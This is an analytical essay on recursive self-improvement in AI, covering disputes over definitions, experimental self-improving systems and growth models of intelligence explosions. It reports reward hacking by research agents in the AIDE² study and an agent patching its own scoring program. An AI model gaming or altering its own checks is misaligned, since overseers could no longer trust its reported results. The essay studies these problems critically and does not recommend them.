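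RSI requires AI systems to get better at AI research. It doesn't require a single quantity called intelligence, and Chollet may be right that there isn't one. The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for this in 2010 when he restated Good's argument. He assumed that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, and added in parentheses that "increases of a certain sort" would be enough. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the passage.

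One can also define such an ability without assuming a general one. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) defines intelligence relative to a domain. Two systems receive the same knowledge and computing budget, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses. Each list's score is the share of its hypotheses that pass an agreed test, with more weight on those ranked higher. The system with the higher average score over many tasks is more intelligent in that domain, but not necessarily in others. In AI research, the hypotheses might be proposed changes to a training method, and the test might be whether the resulting models perform better.

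A forum reply to Chollet, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, answers another of his arguments, which relied on the "no free lunch" theorem. The theorem is, roughly, that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. But most of those problems have no pattern to find, and the reply points out that a machine would only have to outperform people in this universe, which does have patterns. The theorem doesn't rule out fairly general reasoners, such as people.

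Chollet's point about the environment is harder to dismiss, because a shortage of chips, data, software or colleagues could hold back even a brilliant AI researcher. However, AI research also improves parts of that environment by producing better software and cleaner data. His point doesn't show that recursive self-improvement is impossible, because the effect of a shortage depends on how much these improvements relieve it.

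His argument is more effective against what people often infer from RSI. Good concluded that human intelligence would be left far behind, which requires machines to improve in all areas. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects ranking all minds on one scale and warns against assuming that a system that excels at one type of task has broad abilities. An AI lineage might keep getting better at AI research while remaining poor at diplomacy or running a hospital. Riemer and Peter similarly argue that people and machines aren't progressing along a single scale. Anyone who expects RSI to produce superintelligence therefore has to explain why skill at building AI would carry over to everything else.

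### Are Bentley's conditions impossible to meet?

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, called it "nonsense" to think that AI would "magically" start generating better and better AIs by itself. He said an AI can't recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. He thinks these conditions are far from met, and concludes that the experiments people cite are not a credible route to recursive self-improvement.

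Bentley's argument is about difficulty, although the word "nonsense" suggests incoherence. He lists what RSI would require, which takes a fairly clear idea of what it is. He also told Live Science that self-improving computer systems, such as evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning, have existed for decades. He doubts that AI could both do all the research needed to create more powerful successors and stop depending on human expertise and physical equipment.

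Some of his conditions are stronger than others. An AI clearly needs some influence over training to build a better model, and experiments have begun to give AI systems that influence. According to Live Science, a system called A-Evolve-Training tried different training techniques on a language model with 30 billion weights and modestly raised its test scores over four rounds.

Hardware is a more doubtful requirement. The definitions that Cunningham collected include Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett's "software-only singularity", in which AIs that do research improve their own algorithms so that a fixed stock of computers can run more of them. This process might not get very far before it needed more chips. That would limit how long RSI could last, but the process can still be recursive while it runs.

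The need for real-world testing depends on what the AI is meant to be good at. Luuk simulated researchers who differ only in how well they choose which hypothesis to test. A researcher of ability *β* picks the best available hypothesis with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the hypotheses are worth testing, the chance of a productive choice is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. A researcher with *β* = 1 is therefore at most ten times as fast as one with *β* = 0.1, however rare good hypotheses are.

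But even the perfect chooser has to wait for its tests to finish. It needed 902 units of time in a simulated physical domain, where each test took 100 units, and 9.4 in a digital domain, where each test took one. This result depends heavily on the assumption that intelligence never shortens a test, and a clever researcher can sometimes find a quicker one. Still, the result gives Bentley's condition a definite meaning. Developing robots and drugs requires slow physical tests, while developing a faster training program mostly requires tests on a computer, although some of those take weeks.

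The remaining phrase is "by themselves". If it means without human-built chips or electricity, RSI is certainly out of reach for now, but by that standard no human scientist works alone either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a more useful standard, under which autonomous improvement can still depend on human infrastructure, but anyone who claims it must specify how much human involvement remains, and where.

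### Could anything refute the claim?

In September 2026 Willison suggested that RSI was OpenAI's "new AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an older industry goal with no agreed definition. TechCrunch had made the same comparison in May in *RSI Is the New AGI*, calling RSI "just as hard to pin down".

The complaint is that "RSI" can refer to anything from an engineer using a coding assistant to a laboratory that needs no people. Someone who claims that RSI is happening can answer a sceptic by pointing to engineers who already use coding assistants, then later go back to using the term for the laboratory. No observation would force such a speaker to withdraw the claim, so the listener learns almost nothing from it.

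There is good evidence that people use the term this way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines RSI strictly, as a compounding loop, then says this property is "now emerging" because AI systems increasingly automate parts of their own development. But a company could automate half of its development and get a one-time speed-up that doesn't compound.

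Even one person can use the term in two ways. Anthropic's June essay, by Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, used it only for AI systems that build their successors fully autonomously, as Cunningham records. In his newsletter the same month, Clark called this the "maximalist" version and added a "prosaic" one, meaning compounding gains in AI companies' productivity.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that some observers see the same use of AI tools as the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as something more mundane. More facts about how researchers use the tools might not settle that disagreement, because both groups could accept all of them and still differ.

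The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) can have a clear definition even though people use it in several ways. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses "RSI" only for AI systems that build their successors. Helen Toner, who directs CSET, told TechCrunch that merely using AI tools for AI research doesn't qualify, because the classic definition is "really that there are no humans needed". Both definitions exclude nearly everything that AI companies currently report.

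Claims about a process that comes in degrees are harder to test. Pichai's description of RSI as a continuum, for example, seems hard to refute with any observation. Ajeya Cotra of METR has proposed milestones that would make such claims testable. Cunningham quotes her definitions, which are all based on the effect of removing the humans or the AIs. AI research reaches *adequacy* when it can just barely continue without any humans. It reaches *parity* when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the humans. It reaches *supremacy* when removing the humans would raise productivity.

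A company is unlikely to test this by having its researchers stop work for a month, but it could give AI agents whole projects to complete alone and compare the results with those of human teams and mixed teams. Cotra's forecast is also testable. According to TechCrunch, she expects supremacy in AI research within a year of parity, so she would be wrong if humans were still useful three years after parity.

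Her milestones measure how much the research depends on people. An observer would also have to measure whether each system is better at research than the last, because "recursive self-improvement" means both. A laboratory could run without people and still produce successors that were no better at research than their predecessors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that the growing share of work done by AI at companies today does not show that each improvement adds to the capacity for the next.

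### Three attempts at a definition

"The Last AI Built by Humans", a preprint published in September 2026 by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, divides RSI into five levels. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an improvement counts only if it persists beyond a single task and successor systems inherit it. A chatbot correcting one of its own answers therefore doesn't count. The levels suggest fairly concrete things to look for.

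| Level | What the AI does | What would place a system there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out improvement procedures that people designed | People wrote the procedure, and the AI ran it |
| 2 | Chooses how to improve itself | The AI selected a method that people had not specified |
| 3 and 4 | Works out what information or experience it needs, and adapts after release | The AI sought out new data or practice, and kept what it gained in use |
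| 5 | Keeps refining the methods by which AI improves | A new method stays in use, and later rounds gain more than they would have with the old one |

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) applies the scale to a system that improves the skills of robots and other agents while the underlying model stays frozen. The paper places the system on the first three levels and does not claim the fifth. It counts a gain as self-improvement only when the gain is measured against a control lineage, a separate series of versions kept for comparison. A company's claims about RSI would be much easier to check if it reported them this way.

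The top level, improving the method of improvement, is the easiest to claim by mistake. A-Evolve-Training used the results of each round to change how it approached later experiments, but any competent search does something similar. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which sets out a comparable scale for robots, counts a change as higher-level only if it alters the improvement mechanism itself, for example through a new objective or a new rule for selecting candidates, and remains in place for later rounds. Updates that come from running the existing mechanism don't count. To qualify, A-Evolve-Training would therefore need a lasting change to its procedure, and four modestly successful rounds don't establish one.

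The five levels describe what an AI decides and what it changes, but not how much improvement results. A level 5 system could make tiny improvements to its methods and soon stall, while a level 1 system could transform the field by carrying out human procedures extremely fast. The scale also doesn't mark a single moment when RSI arrives. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the preprint describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by humans.

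RAND, the American research organisation, has introduced a taxonomy for activity relevant to RSI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. An observer could check the claim about agendas by finding out who chose a laboratory's research questions, and the claim about successors by finding out who designed its next model.

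The companies keep those records internally. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on what share of the research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. The information about ideas would be especially revealing because AI can write most of a company's code without having thought of any of the improvements, and a single good idea from an AI might matter more than a million lines of code. The word "disclosed" also matters because a company could have a more autonomous system that it hasn't announced.

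Zhang and colleagues propose a sharper boundary, the "introspection threshold". They borrow the idea from John von Neumann, who argued in the late 1940s that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build ones at least as complex as themselves. His self-reproducing machine carried a description of itself on a tape. One part built a new machine from the description, and another copied the tape for the new machine. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that an AI likewise needs access to an adequate description of its own workings before it can sustain recursive self-modification.

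They turn this into four abilities that researchers can test in an AI: modelling its own workings, running that model to predict its own behaviour, comparing the predictions with what happens, and modifying itself to reduce the errors. They judge that current language models can partly model their own workings, are weak at using that model to predict their behaviour, are unreliable at detecting their own errors, and can modify themselves only in shallow ways.

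The clearest test of whether a model has real access to its own workings is whether it predicts its own behaviour better than an outside model trained on records of that behaviour. Zhang and colleagues review conflicting results. One group found such an advantage, while another compared 21 language models and concluded that apparent self-knowledge came from similarities between models.

The tests are useful, but the threshold is less well justified. Zhang and colleagues prove that a self-contained program needs a full description of itself to be capable of *complete* self-modification, which means being able to turn itself, step by step, into any program. An AI can keep improving without that ability. They also acknowledge that crossing the threshold would not guarantee better performance, which depends on how the system evaluates and changes itself.

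The threshold also depends on what counts as part of the system. A language model can't hold a description of all its weights in its working memory. But a laboratory's AI agents might have access to the training code, data and settings that produced the model, which together are instructions for making it. A successor-building system might therefore have something like von Neumann's tape even though the model at its centre couldn't describe itself. If such a system produced several generations of better AI researchers while its models still failed the tests of introspection, the threshold would be irrelevant to successor-building, though it might still matter for self-rewriting.

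### Which senses survive

Self-rewriting is the sense of recursive self-improvement most open to the objection that it is impossible. Kleene's theorem shows that a program can examine and modify itself, so self-rewriting is logically possible, but nobody knows whether a large neural network could make the necessary changes to its own weights, which no one can interpret. The objection that the concept is vague is weak here, because an observer can check whether a running system changed its own program and whether the change made it better at finding the next improvement.

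Successor-building is easier to defend against the charge that it is impossible. People already build better models without understanding their own brains or reading the models' weights, and none of these critics has given a reason in principle why an AI couldn't do the same. The vague part is the phrase "little human direction", which Cotra's milestones or the five-level scale can replace with something an observer can check. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes also measuring the feedback across the whole system of AI and research staff.

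The complaint that "RSI" is too elastic is justified when the term means AI-assisted research, which already happens every day. An executive who uses it this way can't be wrong as long as the company's engineers use AI. The claim becomes informative only when the executive adds that each speed-up makes the next one easier to find, and says by how much.

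## Programs built to improve themselves

Company statements rarely show whether one improvement made the next one easier. Researchers who build self-improving programs usually record how much the program improved in each round, so their claims are easier to check, but they work on a much smaller scale than a company's research staff.

### A machine that needs a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber specified the strictest design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected reward.

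The machine runs two routines side by side. One interacts with the outside world and collects rewards, using any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function *u*. Typically *u* is the expected total of all rewards *r* from the present moment *t* until the end of the machine's life *T*:

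*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)]

The search routine generates candidate rewrites together with attempted proofs. A successful proof has to establish that

*u*(run the rewrite now) > *u*(leave the code alone)

When the routine finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the search routine. The search then continues in the new code unless the rewrite removed it.

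If the machine leaves its code alone, it continues to search, so the value of leaving the code alone already accounts for any better rewrite the search might find later. A proof therefore shows that changing the code now is better than waiting. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is better by the standard of the old one.

This makes self-rewriting a well-defined idea. The "self" is the code, "improvement" means higher expected reward, and the process can be recursive because the routine that finds improvements is part of the code. But people still have to write the first utility function, and the proofs don't show whether later rewrites will raise expected reward more than earlier ones.

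Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, either because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. Some proofs should be easy, since a small edit that doubles the speed of part of the search routine will almost certainly save more time than it takes to install. Most useful changes to a modern AI are harder to prove. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which might help the agent or confuse it, depending on how a company trained the underlying model. Nobody has axioms from which to prove which of these will happen.

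Finding a proof can also take impractically long. The machine's initial search tries small proof-writing programs and gives each one a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. If there are 10 possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about 1 in 10²⁰ of the time, so the search might take 10²⁰ times as long as running that program alone. A computer that performs a billion steps a second needs over 3,000 years for 10²⁰ steps. In theory the machine could rewrite its search to be faster, but it would first have to find a proof that the rewrite was worthwhile.

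### Tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-editing agent from Jeff Clune and the Sakana AI team, runs tests instead of looking for proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model in a simple harness. The harness has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files.

In each round the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few working descendants, though any agent can be picked. The parent examines the logs from its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the resulting agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well. It keeps any new agent that runs and can still edit code, even one that scores worse than its parent.

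Keeping weaker agents was useful. In one run, the score dipped twice along the line of descent that led to the best agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems in a sample from SWE-bench, a test that uses real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves a more precise editing tool and had begun to make several attempts at a task and choose the best.

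The language model's weights never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The researchers had chosen the goal and the tests. The system was therefore finding better ways to use a model, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that these also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% in the first agent's harness and 59.5% in the best agent's.

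A fixed model can also be too weak for the loop to work. *Dalek* (2026) describes an earlier program, STOP, which improves code and is run on its own code. Its average performance rose over successive rounds when it used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by letting the agent edit the procedure that generates new agents.

### Programs that help to train models

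Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for better algorithms by keeping a population of programs. In each round, a language model alters some of the better ones and an evaluator scores the results. The user typically supplies the evaluator, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer also has to write the instructions and an initial version of the code, so people choose both the goal and the test.

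The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster kernels (low-level routines that a chip runs over and over) for matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's uses. Google DeepMind has used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel for training Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so the system has helped to make its own successors.

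The resulting feedback is weak. If a kernel takes up 5% of training time and AlphaEvolve makes it 25% faster, the kernel then takes 4% of the original time and training finishes 1% sooner. A saving this small does little to make the next model better at finding more savings, as with the faster training program described earlier. Further work on the same kernel could save at most another 4%, so later rounds would have to find savings elsewhere.

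*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that took on a larger part of the work. It refined a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for a reasoning competition run by the chip maker NVIDIA. In each of four rounds, eight AI workers started from the same training program, which people had written and checked. One reran it unchanged to measure random variation, and the others tried different changes to the data or training method. Another agent then summarised the results, and a planning agent decided what to try in the next round.

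The system's best score on the competition's leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86, 0.01 below the top human entry. But the planning agent checked the leaderboard after every round, so the final score may partly reflect choices that happened to suit that test.

In the third round, the workers raised an internal development score from 0.84 to 0.93, but the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The planning agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and looked for changes that might lower them while raising the leaderboard score. In the fourth round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score reached 0.86.

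Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system detected that its measure had become misleading. But they had already told the planning agent to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to watch for a gap between the two scores. The new objective also came in the last round, so there was no later round to show whether it would last.

The loop also wasn't recursive in the most important sense. No round started from an earlier round's winning model, and the improved model got better at logic puzzles but did none of the research. Other agents ran the experiments.

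### Models that edit their own weights

Two preprints from November 2026 bear on whether a large neural network can usefully change its own weights. In the first, researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities gave a model access to its own 27 billion weights, some graded answers to maths problems, and a programming workspace without training tools. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions in that experiment, the model withdrew its edit. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. The newspaper found no independent replication.

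*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the newest comparable result, does build one edit on another. It presents SelfWrite, a system tested on the model Qwen3.8-27B. The model answers 500 maths problems four times each. It can then compare one layer's activity on right and wrong answers, and write a program that removes the difference from that layer's weights. Eight independent sessions each produce one edit, and an automatic grader tests these edits on 500 hidden problems. If the best edit beats the current model, the system adopts it, and the edited model writes the next round of edits.

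After five rounds, accuracy on the hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On a separate test not used to choose the edits, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The hidden set has only 2,000 answers, so the five rounds added 24, 10, 2, 14 and 0 correct answers. Zhang and Li write that every later generation found a further improvement, but their results show none in the fifth. Choosing the best of eight edits also favours edits that scored well by luck, which may be why the gain was smaller on the separate test.

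These results weaken the claim that a model can't usefully edit weights that nobody can fully interpret. They don't show that the edited model was better at editing. To test that, the researchers would have to compare these results with a run in which the original model wrote all five rounds of edits.

### Did later rounds gain more?

Most of the systems with published round-by-round scores gained less in later rounds. The table adds two systems that also rewrite harnesses. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes one, and *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the other, AIDE².

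| System | What improved | Who chose the goal and the test | Gains in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Harness of a coding agent | The researchers, using public benchmarks | 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, with dips |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training method for a 30-billion-weight model | NVIDIA set the competition | 0.02, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |
| SelfWrite | Weights of a 27-billion-weight model | The researchers | 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.00 percentage points |
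| *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* | Harness of a 4-billion-weight model | The researchers | 0.048, 0.017, 0.004, then two rounds without a gain |
| AIDE² | Harness of a research agent | The researchers | 0.703 to 0.778 through seven accepted rewrites |

The decline was sometimes temporary. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, edits to the model's tools helped in later rounds, and one version scored 0.305, compared with 0.225 when progress first stalled.

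Shrinking gains on a fixed test don't prove that a system is getting worse at improving itself, because the easiest points are gained first. A-Evolve-Training had little room left below the best human score. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a better criterion, which requires that some part of the old system contributed to making the new one, and that the new one can make a comparable further improvement more efficiently. The paper also notes that if the first improvement takes 10 steps, improvements of the same size can become quicker at most nine times, after which they must get larger for the process to continue.

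The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that suggests improved agents are better at finding further improvements. In a control experiment, the original agent, rather than its improved descendants, made all the modifications. Its gains soon tapered off, and the full system improved more. This doesn't show that the full system's gains accelerated.

Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI ran a more direct test with a system called AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent works on AI research tasks within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code and keeps a rewrite only if it scores better on hidden data. Over eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The final agent scored 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years.

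But that human-built agent ran the outer loop throughout the main experiment, so the experiment didn't show an improved agent improving itself. Srikanth and colleagues then ran what they call an "ignition test", putting an agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop. Over three runs each, scores averaged 0.780 with the improved agent in charge and 0.782 with the human-built one. Scores neared their final level in about half as many steps with the improved agent in charge, but the runs varied too much for the researchers to draw a conclusion, and they thought a decisive test would be prohibitively expensive.

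Other studies haven't settled the question either. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, finds that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but it finds no reliable acceleration.

### Why a model needs an outside check

A model that trains only on its own output tends to degenerate, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose a model uses 100 methods for solving maths problems, all equally often. It writes 100 solutions, picking a method at random each time, and the next model learns only from those. Each method has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never being picked, so the second model learns about 63 methods. The third learns about 47, and after ten rounds only about 16 remain. Even though each model copies its predecessor faithfully, a method that drops out by chance cannot return.

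Hector Zenil makes a more general argument in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). He relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data cannot add information about the source it came from. Enlarging a blurred photograph, for example, doesn't recover details the camera missed. By this argument, a model that only rewrites and relearns its own text can't gain information about the source of its original training data.

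The argument does not apply to a loop that gets information from elsewhere. Suppose a model solves a type of programming problem 5% of the time. Only about 50 of 1,000 attempts work, so training on all of them would mostly reinforce mistakes. Unit tests, which run a program and compare its output with the right answers, can pick out the 50 that work. The next model then trains only on those, and the loop has gained information from the tests about which attempts succeeded.

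A proof checker, which verifies that each step of a proof follows from the rules, supplies no new facts about the outside world, but it does a calculation that the model hadn't done reliably. Zenil's conclusion allows for this kind of check as well as the kind that supplies new facts. He argues that a credible self-improving system must evaluate proposed changes by some standard other than how well they reproduce its current output, and he accepts that a neural network could do this. The claim in his title that self-improvement is "not near" without such a process is therefore not an argument against systems that have one.

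Outside checks do more for correctness than for variety, because a method can't pass a test if the model never tries it. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive helps maintain variety by keeping agents that a simple ranking would discard.

Checks can also reward gains that don't carry over to real use. Srikanth and colleagues had their agents write faster kernels, then tested whether the speedups held up in real training programs. By this measure, the first agent was reward hacking in 55% of cases. The final agent still did so in 32%, though the decline is encouraging because nobody had selected the agents for it.

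A check also stops being independent if the system being checked can alter it. AIDE²'s final agent included a patch to a scoring program that had crashed whenever a single test case failed. The repair was reasonable, but an agent that can change how it is scored could also make high scores easier to get.

Some of the work AI researchers do can't be checked quickly. It can take months to find out whether a research question was worth pursuing, and it is hard to test whether a new model has the goals its makers intended. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, a self-improvement loop could amplify misalignment with each generation while the scores keep rising.

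## When improvement would feed on itself

None of those experiments settled whether one improvement makes the next one easier, and a feedback loop alone doesn't guarantee that it does. Better computer chips run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, yet chips keep getting harder to improve. The effect of the loop depends on how much each gain improves the ability to find the next one.

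Suppose a new tool permanently makes an AI company's research 10% more productive. The company's next models turn out better than they would have been, and because they help with research, they raise its productivity by a further *k* × 10%. That improves the models after them, and so on. If *k* stays constant and below 1, the gains, all measured against the starting level, add up to

10% + *k* × 10% + *k*² × 10% + … = 10% / (1 − *k*)

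With *k* = 0.5, the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and they total 20%. With *k* = 0.9, they total 100%. With *k* = 1 or more, the gains never shrink, and their total grows without limit.

Feedback can therefore be very valuable without sustaining itself. A *k* of 0.9 eventually makes every improvement ten times as large, but progress still stops unless something else, such as more researchers or more chips, keeps starting new series. The gains can also arrive slowly. The first seven provide about half the total, so if each round takes six months, the company waits three years for that half. It is also hard to tell from the early rounds whether the feedback will sustain itself. With *k* = 0.9 the series begins 10, 9, 8.1, and with *k* = 1.1 it begins 10, 11, 12.1, a difference that is easy to miss when research productivity is so hard to measure.

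### Research effort against research hardening

To work out what *k* depends on, researchers have borrowed a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Toby Ord of Oxford University explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* how they apply it to AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power. The software improves at the rate

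d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is the return to research effort. It is at most 1, because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* is research hardening. It is positive because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by what the software can do with it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate:

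(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

With *C* fixed, growth speeds up as the software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, and slows down if *λ* is smaller.

Software that currently doubles every 12 months, with *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.5, would improve at an accelerating rate. Each doubling of *A* doubles the research labour, which makes research about 52% faster, but hardening makes it about 29% slower, so the growth rate rises by 7% per doubling. After five doublings, the doubling time has fallen to about 8.5 months. A modest reduction in *λ*, to 0.35, would make progress slow down instead. The extra labour would make research only 27% faster, which is too little to offset hardening, and after five doublings the doubling time would have risen to about 20 months. The software becomes 32 times better in both cases, but this takes 51 months in the first case and 79 in the second.

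In this model, a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually makes the software about *λ*/*β* per cent better, and software that is 1% better supplies 1% more research labour. So when AI does all the research, *k* is *λ*/*β*, which is 1.2 in the first case and 0.7 in the second.

These results rest on strong assumptions. The model assumes that people contribute nothing, that *λ* and *β* never change, and that each improvement takes effect at once. Computing power is fixed, but the researchers are never held back by a shortage of it for experiments or training. Finally, the model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds the last assumption implausible, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development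 of OpenAI's first GPT models.

### Why speed is a poor sign

Mikhail Burtsev drops two of these assumptions in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. In his model, people can still do part of the research, and an improvement takes time to make later research better. He starts with the recursive gain, which is how much a small rise in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. He multiplies it by the fraction of this potential that survives testing and reaches the next model, then divides by research hardening to get a "recursive reproduction number".

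The name recalls epidemics, in which an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. Here, an improvement must cause more than enough further improvement to offset hardening. For example, if the recursive gain is 0.8 and three quarters of it gets through, the realised gain is 0.6. With hardening of 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.2, as in the first case above. The two results match because, when capability is measured as the logarithm of *A*, the realised gain corresponds to *λ* and hardening to *β*, so Burtsev's condition that the number exceed 1 becomes *λ* > *β*.

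He tests the effect of delay by following a small lead, *ξ*, over the path that AI would otherwise have taken:

d*ξ*/d*t* = *v* × [*g* × *ξ*(*t* − *τ*) − *σ* × *ξ*(*t*)]

The realised gain *g* adds to the lead in proportion to the lead's size one delay *τ* earlier, while hardening *σ* reduces it in proportion to its current size. The lead grows if *g* exceeds *σ*, however long the delay. The delay does limit how fast the lead grows, because the lead can at most multiply by the reproduction number in each cycle.

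The overall pace of progress, *v*, multiplies both terms, so it doesn't move the threshold either. A company that hires more researchers or spends more money can progress very fast while its reproduction number stays below 1. The number can also be above 1 while the company's lead grows slowly. In the first worked case, with a delay of six months, a lead would grow by only about 6% a year. A company 10% ahead of its expected path would be 10.6% ahead a year later, and nobody would notice that while the software was doubling. So fast progress alone doesn't prove that the recursive gain is large or that it exceeds hardening. Burtsev argues that researchers have to estimate both the gain and the hardening over several generations of models.

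Feedback can matter even when the reproduction number stays below 1. In one set of simulations, AI without any feedback reached what Burtsev labelled AGI after 24 years and what he labelled superintelligence after 96. Feedback that kept the number below 1 cut these times to about 21 and 74 years, and the strongest feedback he tried cut them to 4.5 and just under 5 years. These times are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the parameters and he chose values that show different kinds of behaviour. He also assumed that each approach to AI has a limit and that research gets much harder near it. In every scenario where the reproduction number rises above 1, it later falls back below 1, though a new approach could raise it again.

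The threshold also applies to groups of companies. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 on its own, but each improvement at one also produces 0.4 times as much improvement at the other, through published papers or departing staff. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. The industry would be accelerating even though each company could truthfully report that its own feedback was too weak to sustain itself.

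### The shapes growth can take

In the first worked case, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and *A* goes to infinity in the equation after about 14 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity. The usual view is that the equation describes part of the process and then stops applying.

He adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching a singularity. In the model above, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, partly because the model treats feedback as continuous. In practice, a company has to design, train and test each AI system before that system can help with the next. A finite number of finite steps cannot reach infinity, however large each step is. A singularity therefore requires the time per step, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero quickly enough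 for infinitely many steps to fit into a finite period.

He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, because factories need that long to make chips. The AIs then complete four doublings in three and three-quarter years, and one every three months after that. Speed then grows 16-fold a year, which is extremely fast but only exponential.

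Ord thinks a real explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential rate of human research and accelerate as AI shortened the generation time. It would then settle into a faster exponential once the generation time could fall no further, and finally level off. He therefore wants companies to report their generation times. He also warns that growth could be dangerous without changing shape, since AI that made research ten times faster would produce a decade of progress every year.

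Ord's analysis makes any measurement of an explosion harder to interpret. Whether growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo rating scale, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Measurements over a short period also can't show whether a singularity is coming, because that depends on how the process behaves at every higher level. Ord considers a measured return above 1 limited evidence for an explosion.

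### Estimates of the return

Researchers estimate the ratio *λ*/*β*, the return to software research, because nobody has reliable separate values of *λ* and *β* for AI research. They divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort, so the return is 1 if both doubled equally often. The method assumes that both grew steadily over the period.

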